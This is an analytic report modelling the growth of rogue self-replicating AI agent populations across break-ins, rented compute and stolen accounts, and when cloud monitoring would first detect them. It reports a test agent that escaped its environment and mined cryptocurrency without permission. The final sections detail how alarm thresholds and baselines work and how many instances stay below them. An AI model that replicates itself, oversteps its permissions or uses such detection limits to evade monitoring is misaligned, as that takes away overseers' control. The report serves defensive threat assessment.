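Palisade also built a public simulator that extends its measured times and success rates to a larger population. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours when set to Opus's success rate. Twelve hours allow 16 attempts of 45 minutes each, so the formula gives 1.81^16, or about 13,300 copies.

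The simulator and the formula agree because they do much the same arithmetic, so their agreement does not make the result more likely in practice. The result is also very sensitive to the copying time. Shortening each attempt from one hour to 30 minutes raises the number of copies after twelve hours from about 1,200 to 1.5 million.

The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. But 13,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B would need 26,000 H100s, about a third of the capacity of the CoreWeave data centre in Marble. All of those chips would have to be in machines that the agents could reach and break into. The population would have to take over nearly 6,000 of them in the last 45 minutes.

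It also assumes that each copy is as good at copying as Opus 4.6, but the model Opus installed in the experiment was Qwen3.5-122B. If one Opus agent kept installing Qwen with 81 per cent success, and each Qwen copy succeeded 19 per cent of the time, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours instead of 13,000. The larger figure applies to a model with Opus 4.6's abilities that can also copy its own weights, as a future open-weight model might. The Decoder reports that the researchers call that figure an upper limit.

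### Adding the time to find a machine

The doubling times from Palisade's experiment are best treated as lower bounds, because the agents did not have to look for targets. Every target had an exploitable flaw, no real defences and chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues say that finding such machines on the internet is probably the main bottleneck, and that few internet-facing servers have suitable chips.

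Copying could also take longer outside the laboratory. Qwen3.5-122B's files take up 119 gigabytes. Moving them between two environments on the same server is quick, but sending them over the internet would take at least 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second.

Let s be the average time an instance needs to find a machine it can attempt to use. If it needs a new one for every attempt, the formula becomes

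T = (τ + s) × ln 2 / ln(1 + q)

With τ still at 45 minutes, the search time soon dominates:

| Search time per attempt | Doubling time at 81% success | At 33% | At 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes | 1.8 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 1 day | 1.2 days | 2.5 days | 4.1 days |
| 1 week | 8.2 days | 17 days | 28 days |
| 30 days | 35 days | 73 days | 120 days |

If finding a usable machine takes a week, the population takes about eight days to double even at Opus 4.6's success rate. Eliminating the 45-minute copying time would shorten the doubling time by less than an hour.

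The table assumes that an instance gets only one attempt at each machine, perhaps because a failed attempt crashes the machine or leads its owner to close the security hole. If an instance can keep trying the same machine, the success rate matters much less. At a 19 per cent success rate, it needs an average of 5.3 attempts, or about four hours, after each week-long search. It would therefore add a copy about every 7.2 days, and the population would double in about that time rather than in 28 days.

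One instance can also run many agents, so it could search for or attack several machines at once. If it made ten simultaneous attempts, each with a 19 per cent chance of success, it would add an average of 1.9 copies in the time one attempt takes. If targets were supplied, the population would double in 29 minutes, less than the 53 minutes calculated for Opus. The lower bound therefore holds only if each instance attacks one machine at a time.

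Nobody has published a measured search time for self-replicating AI agents on the open internet. The example uses a week to show how strongly the doubling time depends on s, but the actual search time could be much shorter if the agents exploit a very common security hole, or much longer if they need machines with data-centre chips.

### Slower growth in a test network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what happens when agents have to explore. The researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one A100. They let it operate without help for seven days and repeated the experiment 15 times.

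On average, the worm spread to 20.4 machines in a week and went through 5.1 generations of copies, or one about every 33 hours. Counting the starting machine, the total grew from 1 to 21.4, which is 4.4 doublings, with an average doubling time of 38 hours. That is about 21 times as long as the 1.8 hours implied by Palisade's trials with Qwen3.6-27B, even though every machine in the network had at least one vulnerability and there was no antivirus software or active firewall.

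Guan and colleagues found that the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets, so the 38-hour average does not describe steady exponential growth. Starting from one machine, the worm could double only five times in a network of 33, so the experiment could not show how it would grow in a much larger network.

Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having chips that could run the model. The others could launch attacks but had to send their requests to a model running elsewhere, so most of the infected machines did not count as instances for measuring computing capacity. Even if the worm had infected all five that could run the model, the number of instances would have grown only from one to six in the week, an average doubling time of about 2.7 days.

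In the main experiments, a shared pool of chips served every agent, instead of separate models running on those five machines. According to the paper, this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one machine. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm installed and ran the model in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. That success rate is high enough for fast growth, so the shortage of suitable machines would limit growth more.

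### Household devices and other tests

A population on household devices would have more machines to choose from, but each could do less. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that such a population would double in about a day, but Zhou and Freeman wrote only "days". Neither estimate comes from observing a population double.

A doubling time of "days" is plausible given the speed of the hardware. At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 television boxes in the Anthropic experiment would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If an agent needed 100,000 tokens to find and take over enough devices for another copy, generating the text alone would take about three days. The 100,000 figure is illustrative, and a smaller model would run faster. But a model spread over 15 boxes would need 15 more for the population to double.

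Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, so it would not need identical devices. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, these tests left out some security steps.

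Copies might improve by learning from earlier ones. Digital Trends reports that in one of the Anthropic tests, instances of a 9-billion-parameter model read notes left by their predecessors, and their success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. If the success rate of copying attempts rose by as much and each attempt took the same time, the doubling time would fall by almost 40 per cent. An estimate based only on the first few copies would then overstate the doubling time.

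Other studies give success rates but no usable doubling time. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested models that already had access to the machine where they would install the copy. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70 per cent of the time, according to Air and colleagues. This result shows that installation can work without much specialised software, but the test did not include the search or the break-in.

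Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But in December 2025 the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. Later models did much better in Palisade's tests, but those tests supplied the targets and did not measure how long a copy could survive.

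### The experts' objections

Security experts who commented on Palisade's work mostly questioned how much of it would apply to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less impressive results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely accept this point and add that real applications rarely expose login details the way their test applications did.

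In the formula, stronger defences reduce q and increase s. If the success rate fell from 81 to 5 per cent and each attempt still took 45 minutes, the doubling time would be 10.7 hours. A population held back only by failed attempts could therefore still grow quickly by the standards of the previous section. Only long searches or heavy losses would stretch the doubling time to weeks.

The size of the files is a separate objection. O'Reilly thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new copy would almost certainly give the agents away. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says that copying a full language model is very different from spreading a small worm. He considers it currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to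 replicate because of the amount of hardware required.

Air and colleagues reply that moving large models is routine on machine learning infrastructure. They also expect capable models to need less hardware over time. Their first point is strongest for AI data centres, where the suitable chips are, because a transfer that would look odd in an ordinary office may be normal there. But Watkins's argument about the most powerful models still holds, since Palisade's agents installed a model small enough to fit on two chips.

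### Growth paid for by earnings

Agents that rent their hardware do not need to find a vulnerable machine, but they have to pay for it. Let K be the cost of starting a new instance, e what each instance earns per day and c what it costs to run per day. Each instance saves e − c, so N instances can together afford N × (e − c)/K new ones a day. Growth is again exponential, with

T ≈ ln 2 × K / (e − c)

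Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, which can run either of the smaller Qwen3.6 models, at $1 to $2 an hour. At the midpoint, the rent c is $36 a day. If deposits, fees and set-up cost another 30 days' rent, K is $1,080. An instance that earns $50 a day then saves $14 a day, which gives a doubling time of 53 days. At $100 a day, it saves $64 and the doubling time falls to 12 days. Doubling the earnings makes growth more than four times as fast because the rent stays at $36 a day.

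The formula is approximate because nobody can rent a fraction of an instance. A single instance earning $50 a day would need 77 days to save the first $1,080. If the instances pool their savings, the second doubling takes 64 days, the third takes 59, and later doublings gradually approach 53 days.

The calculation treats the $1,080 as an extra cost on top of rent. If the provider instead wanted each month's rent in advance, the new instance would have no rent to pay for its first 30 days, and the long-run doubling times would be about 30 and eight days rather than 53 and 12.

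When start-up costs equal m days' rent, the formula simplifies to

T ≈ 0.693 × m / (e/c − 1)

The doubling time therefore depends on the ratio of an instance's earnings to its rent, not on the instance's size. If starting a new instance costs 30 days' rent, the population doubles in 208 days when each instance earns 1.1 times its rent, 21 days when it earns twice its rent, and 10 days when it earns three times its rent. The reference instance rents for about $156 a day at the $6.50 an hour used earlier, so it would have to earn about $312 a day for the population to double every 21 days.

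Growth near break-even is very sensitive to prices. If rents rose by 30 per cent, as they did in early 2026, an instance on an A100 that earned $50 a day would save only $3.20 a day, and its start-up cost would rise to $1,404. Its doubling time would rise from 53 days to 304. For an instance earning $100 a day, the doubling time would rise only from 12 days to 18.

The main unknown is e, because the replication experiments gave agents machines to attack and none measured what the agents could earn. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This doesn't show that the agent could earn more than the computing power would cost to rent. The $50 and $100 figures are therefore examples. An agent that earns less than $36 a day could not afford to rent even one A100.

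### Stolen accounts and mixed routes

Agents running on a stolen account with an AI service don't need to copy model weights, so they could probably start more agents within minutes until they reached the account's spending or usage limit. After that, growth would depend on how quickly they could get access to another account. If each account supported the equivalent of one reference instance and every instance took a week to obtain another account, the population would double in a week. If one account supported a hundred instances, the population could quickly double up to 6.6 times, then would stop growing until the agents obtained another account.

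A population could use several routes at once. If its instances could do so without slowing each other down, the growth rates would add:

1/T = 1/T1 + 1/T2

If break-ins alone would double the population every eight days and earnings alone every 12, the two together would double it every 4.8 days. The faster route has the most effect on the combined doubling time. If earnings alone took 53 days to double the population, adding them to the same break-ins would shorten the doubling time only from eight days to about seven.

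For a population that breaks into servers with AI chips, the search time decides whether growth takes hours or weeks. An estimate in days or weeks is more realistic than Palisade's 53 minutes unless there is reason to think that vulnerable machines are plentiful. A newly discovered hole in widely used AI software could provide such a reason. The doubling times for each route, before losses, are:

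| Route | Doubling time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, targets supplied | 53 minutes | Air and colleagues measured the success rate and copying time, but Opus installed Qwen instead of itself |
| Break-ins by Qwen3.5-122B, targets supplied | 3 hours, or almost 9 if the copies must continue unaided | Air and colleagues measured both success rates, the second in only 32 trials |
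| Break-ins with a one-day search per attempt | 1.2 to 4.1 days | Measured success rates, assumed search time |
| Break-ins with a one-week search per attempt | 8 to 28 days | Measured success rates, assumed search time |
| Spread through a small, undefended network | 1.6 days for machines, at least 2.7 for instances | Averages calculated from the seven-day runs by Guan and colleagues, whose worm did not grow exponentially |
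| Household devices | Days | Expectation by Zhou and Freeman, based on tests of separate abilities and simplified replication |
| Rented A100s | 53 days at $50 a day, 12 days at $100 | Published rents, assumed start-up costs and earnings |
| Stolen accounts | Minutes up to the account's limit, then roughly the time needed to obtain another | Reasoning only, with no measured replication rate |

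## Correcting for false starts, losses and limits to growth

The doubling times estimated for each route assume that every instance keeps running, but an owner might reinstall a hijacked server, a provider might close a stolen account, or the money for a rented machine might run out. A smooth exponential can account for such losses while the population is fairly large and has room to grow. It is misleading when there are only a few instances, when growth depends on how many instances are working together, or when usable machines run short.

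The simplest model with losses is a birth-death process. Each instance adds another at an average rate b and disappears at an average rate d, regardless of what the others do. The average population grows at the rate b − d, so the earlier formula for the doubling time becomes

T = 0.693 / (b − d)

Without losses, T would be 0.693/b. Losses therefore lengthen the doubling time by a factor of b/(b − d). An instance lasts 1/d on average, which gives these doubling times:

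| Doubling time without losses | If instances last 7 days | If they last 30 days | If they last 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 days | 1.6 days | 1.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 8 days | population shrinks | 13 days | 9.2 days |
| 28 days | population shrinks | population shrinks | 51 days |

The population grows only if its instances last, on average, more than 1.44 times the loss-free doubling time. That minimum is about 76 minutes if the population would double every 53 minutes without losses, and about 40 days if it would double every 28 days. The loss rate is at least as uncertain as the search time, because Palisade's trials measured neither.

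### Chance and the first few instances

A single instance might disappear before it makes its first copy, even if instances make two copies on average. Let q be the probability that its whole line eventually dies out. The first event is a loss with probability d/(b + d). Otherwise it is a copy, and then two independent lines both have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

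The solutions are 1 and d/b. If b is greater than d, a line from one founder dies out with probability d/b, and the lines from n founders all die out with probability (d/b)^n.

The average population counts lines that have died out as zero, so the surviving lines are larger than the average, eventually by a factor of b/(b − d). Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, give an extreme example from evolution. They model a group of species that began 500 million years ago, in which each species splits at a rate of 0.5107 per million years and goes extinct at a rate of 0.5. Smooth growth would produce about 210 species by now, but a surviving group has about 10,000, which is larger by the factor b/(b − d), here 48. Only 2.1 per cent of such groups survive to the present.

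If b = 2d, an average rogue instance makes two copies before it disappears. With a population that doubles every three days, an instance lasts 4.3 days on average and makes a copy about every 2.2 days. Half of all lines, each consisting of a starting instance and its descendants, eventually die out. Most of these failures come early, with a third of all lines gone after three days and 47 per cent after nine. By day 30 the average across all lines, including those that have died out, is 1,024 instances, while the surviving lines average about 2,000.

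In this example, surviving lines take 29.4 days on average to reach 1,000 instances, compared with 29.9 days from the smooth formula. The difference is less than one doubling time because a few very lucky lines pull up the survivors' average size.

The spread around that average is a bigger problem. *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models* (Morris, Maclean and Black, 2023) simulates epidemics that start from one infected person. Early growth is erratic, but once many people are infected, each outbreak follows nearly the same curve, shifted earlier or later by what happened at the start. In the birth-death model, the shift has a standard deviation of 1.28/(b − d), or 1.85 doubling times. With a doubling time of three days, this is 5.6 days, and nine out of ten surviving populations reach 1,000 instances between day 22 and day 40. With a doubling time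 of 30 days, they do so between day 221 and day 398.

The spread in the time taken to reach a threshold is the same number of doublings for any large threshold. With a three-day doubling time, the smooth formula gives 53 days to reach one per cent of world capacity (200,000 reference instances), and nine out of ten surviving populations get there between day 45 and day 63. *A characterisation of the reconstructed birth-death process through time rescaling* (2019) derives a similar spread for estimates of how long ago a population began, so an investigator who found a large rogue population would be about as uncertain about when it started.

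Other ratios of b to d change the results considerably:

| Copies per instance lifetime (b/d) | Chance that one founder's line dies out | Survivors' size relative to the average | Average time to a large threshold, compared with the smooth formula | Founders needed for a 95% chance that some line survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 11 times | 2.6 doublings sooner | 32 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 3 times | 0.8 doublings sooner | 8 |
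| 2 | 50% | 2 times | 0.2 doublings sooner | 5 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.25 times | 0.5 doublings later | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 times | 0.7 doublings later | 2 |

Populations that survive grow unusually fast at first, because those that start slowly are more likely to die out. By Budd and Mann's formula, when the copying rate b is twice the loss rate d, a surviving population initially grows at a rate of about 1.5b, three times its long-run rate. Measuring only a surviving population's first few copies would therefore probably underestimate its long-run doubling time.

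The model assumes that instances disappear independently, but a patch to one piece of software, or the closure of one account, could remove hundreds at once. A population that depends on a single security hole is therefore more likely to be wiped out than its size suggests.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that unauthorised copies can accumulate without limit even if every line dies out, provided that a growing authorised population keeps producing new ones. Suppose a rogue instance lasts ten days and makes half a copy on average. One escape a day would then sustain about 20 rogue instances. If the developer's fleet doubled and escapes doubled with it, the number would rise to about 40. The rogue total would follow the growth of the developer's fleet and stop growing when escapes stopped increasing.

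### A critical size for groups that work together

In the birth-death model, an instance in a group of a hundred is no better at copying than one working alone. Crawley and Tanaka consider what happens if agents pool their work and larger groups succeed more often. Their growth equation is

τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

As in their simpler equation, τ is the length of an attempt, κ is the number added per member after a success, and μ is the fraction lost. This equation adds p(N), the probability that a joint attempt by N members succeeds. The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which they call p_crit.

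To find how p depends on N, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the work required, but removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If useful work is proportional to the number of members, this gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate of a group of size N_ref that someone has tested. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, which determines how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population:

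N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 per cent. The population needs 20 per cent to replace its losses, so the tested group would decline. With β = 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces the failure rate by only 2.4 per cent of its current value. But the failure rate needs to fall only from 90 to 80 per cent, which takes 4.9 doublings:

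N_crit = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A population of more than 463 of these agents would therefore grow, even though the test on 16 showed decline. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. *Pushed beyond the brink*, a mathematical study of the effect, contrasts it with a weak Allee effect, in which members of a small population do worse but still replace themselves. A weak effect would slow the first doublings without creating a critical size below which the population shrinks.

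A group below the critical size could still last for weeks. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) gives the distribution of the time a declining population takes to die out. If each instance had a 10 per cent chance per day of adding a copy and a 20 per cent chance of disappearing, a group of 16 would last about 27 days on average, and a group of 400 about 59 days. This calculation assumes constant rates, whereas in Crawley and Tanaka's model the larger group would succeed more often and decline more slowly.

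The critical size of 463 is very sensitive to the inputs. If the 16 agents succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, it would fall to about 90. If defenders increased losses by a quarter, so that the population needed a success rate of 25 per cent, it would rise to about 2,900. A developer would therefore have to remeasure it for each new model, as Crawley and Tanaka recommend.

### How much collaboration helps

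Nobody has measured β for self-replication. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests agents on writing working attacks for known software flaws. They got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in their example unchanged, the critical size would range from about 90 to 1,800. Each fit uses three points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the results only as a consistency check.

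*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups of agents on a different task, giving them six hours to rebuild complex software without internet access. On five difficult programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 per cent with one agent to 28.8 per cent with 128. On one of these programs, pandoc, it rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 55.1 per cent with 1,024. If the share of tests passed behaves like a success probability, these results imply a β of 0.026 and a critical size of roughly 1,500 for the five programs, and a β of 0.056 and a critical size of roughly 130 for pandoc.

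With eight agents, the average score on the five programs was only 20.7 per cent. Someone who stopped the experiment there would have estimated β at 0.008 and the critical size at more than 20 million. This supports Crawley and Tanaka's argument for testing larger groups in controlled conditions, though rebuilding software is very different from breaking into machines and keeping access to them.

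Collaboration can also make agents worse. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents. The largest organisations beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, but did not help with coding. When two other models used the same arrangement without that training, each scored lower than it did alone on 12 of the 16. For agents like these, β could be negative, in which case a larger group would be less likely to grow.

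Conservation biologists have a more direct way to find a critical size. In *Establishment probability in newly founded populations*, Gusset, Müller and Grimm (2012) estimate how many animals people need to release for a new population to become established. They use a population model to find P0(t), the fraction of populations that have died out by time t, and plot −ln(1 − P0(t)) against t. Extending the straight part of the line back to time zero gives the probability of establishment. Researchers could do the same with repeated runs of AI agents in a closed network, starting from different numbers of agents. This would measure survival and copying together, instead of inferring growth from success on a related task.

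### Assumptions that favour growth

Most of Crawley and Tanaka's assumptions make growth easier. They assume that the population loses a constant fraction of its members, although a larger population might attract more attention and lose a larger fraction. They also assume that machines, accounts and other resources do not become scarce. Each success adds members in proportion to the group's size, as if one discovery gave every member access to a new machine. Finally, they assume that new members are as capable as the old ones on average, unlike the Qwen copies that Claude Opus installed in Palisade's experiment.

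Assuming that useful work grows in proportion to the group also favours growth. Crawley and Tanaka tested alternatives with the other numbers in the example unchanged. If work grows more slowly, as N^0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. If a communication bottleneck makes work level off, the critical size is 550, but no group can grow unless β is above about 0.026, almost exactly the lower value from Zhan and colleagues' results. If members of very large groups interfere with each other, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 members.

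The growth equation also tracks the average outcome, which can be misleading when all the agents depend on the same attempt. Suppose a success doubles the group and a fifth of its members disappear during every attempt. A group of 600 has a 20.7 per cent chance of success, so it either rises to 1,080 or falls to 480, and the probability-weighted average is 604. But a group that succeeds once in five attempts ends up 26 per cent smaller, because four losses of a fifth outweigh one gain of 80 per cent.

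*Pushed beyond the brink* recommends defining an Allee effect by the geometric mean, which multiplies gains and losses together, when conditions vary randomly as they do here. By that measure, the critical size in this example is about 7,800, not 463. If each success enlarged the group by only a tenth and each attempt shrank it by 2 per cent, the critical size would be about 615. The size of each gain therefore matters as well as the average, but the published equation omits it.

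The model's assumption that each agent's ability stays fixed lowers its growth estimate, because it leaves out copies that learn from their predecessors, as some did in Anthropic's tests. The collaboration gain is untested and could raise or lower the estimate.

### Starting with a large group

A population with 463 founders, each on its own reference instance, starts log2(463) = 8.9 doublings ahead of one that grows from a single instance. It needs 8.8 doublings to reach 1 per cent of world capacity, instead of 17.6. At a constant doubling time of three days, that takes 26 days instead of 53.

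However, the 463 members in the theory are agents, and if 30 of them share each instance, they occupy only about 15 instances and remove 3.9 doublings. OpenAI's group of about 10,000 mathematics agents was more than 20 times the critical size in the example. The comparison holds only if those agents could operate independently, because a centrally controlled group counts as one member.

A large group is also much less likely to die out by chance. If b = 2d and losses are independent, the chance that the lines of all ten founders die out is about 0.1 per cent. The standard deviation of the time to reach a given size also falls, from 1.85 doubling times with one founder to about 1 doubling time with ten. But losses are least likely to be independent just after an escape, because a group that starts on one developer's systems might be easy to shut down all at once.

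A population just above the critical size grows slowly at first. If, as before, κ is 1, μ is 0.2 and each attempt takes a day, the averaged equation gives a doubling time of about 320 days at 500 members, 33 days at 1,000 and 4.5 days at 200,000. A population of 1,000 would take about 77 days to reach 200,000. Applying the final 4.5-day doubling time throughout would give an estimate of only 35 days.

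Whether the founders stay together after an escape also matters. *The spread of non‐native species*, a review of biological invasions, explains that small groups at the edge of an invasion can fall below the critical density and die out, even where conditions are otherwise good. A rogue population scattered across separate networks could have the same problem if its groups were unable to communicate. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, five isolated groups of 100 would all decline, while one group of 500 would slowly grow.

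### Running out of machines

Exponential growth cannot continue once most of the usable machines are taken. For a population that breaks into servers, that point could come early, because few internet-facing servers have suitable chips. The usual correction is the logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to the share of machines already in use. If there is room for M instances,

N(t) = M / (1 + (M/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

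Here T is the doubling time while machines are plentiful. Take a pool of 5,000 usable machines, each with room for one reference instance, and a population that starts from one instance and doubles every three days:

| Population | Share of the pool | Day reached by exponential growth | Day reached by logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 26.9 | 27.4 |
| 2,500 | 50% | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| 4,500 | 90% | 36.4 | 46.4 |
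| 4,950 | 99% | 36.8 | 56.8 |

If a population starts small, saturation delays its reaching a fraction f of the pool by log2(1/(1 − f)) doublings. The delay is 0.15 doublings at a tenth of the pool, one at half and 3.3 at nine tenths. An estimate can therefore ignore saturation if the threshold is well below the size of the pool.

If the threshold is larger than the pool, the population never reaches it. All 5,000 instances would use 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.07 per cent of the 15 million in Epoch AI's January total and 0.025 per cent of the 40 million estimated for December. A threshold below 0.1 per cent is hard to justify, so this population would never be noticeable in world capacity figures.

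Losses reduce the maximum population. If a machine becomes available again after its instance disappears, and a shortage of machines slows only the additions, the population levels off at M × (1 − d/b), which is 2,500 instances when b = 2d. If the population initially doubled every three days, it would still lose and replace about 580 instances a day at that size, and each loss might leave evidence on somebody's machine.

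If owners also close the security hole when they remove an instance, the pool of vulnerable machines shrinks. The population then peaks and declines, as epidemics do in Morris and colleagues' simulations when people recover and become immune. With b = 2d and 5,000 machines, the standard epidemic equations give a peak of about 770 instances, which would use only 0.004 per cent of world capacity. Roughly 4,000 machines would have hosted an instance by the time the population died out.

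A population that rents machines has a different limit, which is its income. If many instances sell the same kind of work, the price of that work may fall until they earn no more than their rent. Growth would then stop even with plenty of chips available.

### Which correction matters at which size

Chance matters most for the first few instances, and for longer if the population barely replaces its losses. When instances are copied only 10 per cent faster than they are lost (b = 1.1d), a population of ten has a 39 per cent chance of dying out, and it takes about 50 to bring the risk below 1 per cent. If the population has a critical size, that matters next. The critical size ranges from about 90 members to several thousand in the examples, and a group below it has no doubling time, so it needs a different calculation. A constant doubling time works best once the population is well past both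 problems and while it uses less than about a tenth of its pool of machines. Once it uses more than half the pool, the number of machines matters more than the doubling time.

Under the smooth formula, a population that starts from one instance and doubles every three days reaches 1,000 instances in 30 days. The corrections for chance and saturation change this result. With the same initial doubling time, a copying rate twice the loss rate (b = 2d) and 5,000 usable machines, half of all starts fail, and nine out of ten surviving populations reach 1,000 instances between about day 24 and day 42. The survivors then level off at around 2,500 instances if machines become available again after each loss. They never reach the 20,000 instances that would make up 0.1 per cent of world capacity.

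## When the first alarm would go off

A population too small to show up in world computing figures can still set off an alarm on the first account or server it uses. The timing depends mostly on how much an instance stands out from the activity around it.

### Normal ranges and limits

Monitoring software usually works from a baseline, a record of normal values for some quantity, such as a customer's daily chip use, the data leaving a server or the charges on an account. It calculates the average and the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically stray from the average. It raises an alert when a new value passes a limit, such as three standard deviations above the average.

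If a customer uses an average of 1,000 GPU-hours a day (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the limit is 300 GPU-hours above that average. A reference instance running all day uses 48 GPU-hours, so about six instances reach the limit. A population that starts with one instance grows to that size in fewer than three doublings.

If a cloud provider has a million GPUs and the number in use has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, its limit is 30,000 GPUs above average. The rogue population reaches that limit at 15,000 instances, after about 14 doublings. If it doubles every three days, it passes the provider's limit on day 42. If it stays in the one customer's account, it passes that customer's limit on day 8.

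Customers tend to raise and lower their use together, for example on weekdays and holidays. If their use varied independently, most of the ups and downs would cancel, and the provider's total would be much steadier. About 24,000 customers of the size in the example would fill a million GPUs, and their combined use would then have a standard deviation of only 0.06 per cent. In that case, the limit would be about 970 instances.

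### The price of sensitivity

If daily use follows a bell curve, it exceeds the three-standard-deviation limit by chance on 0.135 per cent of days. A single account would set off a false alarm about once every two years. A provider that tests a million accounts daily would get about 1,350 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 28 people working eight-hour shifts. If rogue instances set off alarms in 20 more accounts, those would make up less than 1.5 per cent of the day's alarms.

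Raising the alarm limit to five standard deviations would increase the customer's limit only from six instances to ten, or 0.7 doublings, but it would prevent fewer false alarms than a bell curve predicts. The bell curve gives about two a week across the million accounts. Real use has more extreme days than that, because companies launch products and run occasional large jobs. If one account in 10,000 has a large legitimate surge on any given day, the provider gets 100 false alarms a day at almost any limit.

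Comparing new events directly with past ones avoids assuming a bell curve. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* proposes giving each outbreak a "rarity score" based on the proportion of past outbreaks that were more extreme. A score of 3 means that one in 1,000 past outbreaks was more extreme. The simpler version scores only the total number of cases. The other version also scores the highest daily number of cases, and raises an alarm if either figure is rare enough. A provider could score bursts of account abuse in the same way, but it would need records of at least a thousand earlier bursts for a score of 3 to be meaningful.

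The provider could also watch the number of alerts. If accounts vary independently, a daily average of 1,350 alerts has a standard deviation of about 37, so 110 extra accounts triggering alerts would pass a three-standard-deviation limit. Even with six reference instances in each, those accounts would hold a population of only 660, far below the 15,000 needed to noticeably change the provider's total.

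Attacks come in bursts, though, so the number of alerts is less reliable than this suggests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that decoy systems run by the security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on AI infrastructure in three months, nearly 81,000 of them within 11 days. That is about 7,400 a day during the burst and 120 a day otherwise, so an alert threshold based on the quiet days would have triggered alerts throughout the burst.

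### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative test can find an excess that is too small to cross the limit on any one day. Each day, the software measures the difference from the average in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. A common choice is an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alert when the total reaches 5.

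Two reference instances in the customer's account would add 96 GPU-hours a day, or 0.96 standard deviations. The daily test would catch them on about one day in 48. The cumulative total would rise by an average of 0.46 a day and reach 5 in about 11 days.

For a growing population, the benefit of a cumulative test depends on the doubling time. Ignoring random variation, a cumulative test on the provider's total would raise an alert at about 4,600 instances if the population doubled every 30 days, seven weeks before it reached 15,000. If the population doubled every three days, the alert would come at about 12,000 instances, only a day sooner than with the daily test.

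Providers also have to update their baselines, because legitimate use keeps growing. Suppose the software compares each day with the average of the previous 30. If the rogue population doubles every 30 days, its average size over that period is 72 per cent of its present size, so only 28 per cent counts as excess. The population then sets off the alarm at about 54,000 instances instead of 15,000, nearly two months later. If it doubles every three days, the delay is only 16 hours.

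### A chance per instance per day

High computing use is only one possible cause of an alarm. A firewall might flag an instance's network traffic, or the owner of a hijacked machine might complain that it has become slow. A single number, h, can represent the chance per day that one instance causes an alarm for any reason.

With N instances, the chance of an alarm in a short time dt is h × N × dt. The chance that no alarm has gone off by time t is therefore e^(−hA), where A is the number of instance-days so far (ten instances running for three days make 30 instance-days). For a population that grows exponentially,

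A = (N − N0) × T / ln 2

The median time of the first alarm is when e^(−hA) equals one half, so hA = ln 2. Substituting for A gives the size of the population at that time:

N − N0 = (ln 2)² / (hT) ≈ 0.48 / (hT)

The time itself follows from the usual formula, t = T × log2(N/N0).

Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, derive an equivalent formula for plant diseases. They calculate how widespread an infection will be when inspectors first find it, given how fast it spreads, how often inspectors take samples and how reliable the test is. If the test can detect an infection immediately, their median is the same as the one here, apart from the small correction for N0.

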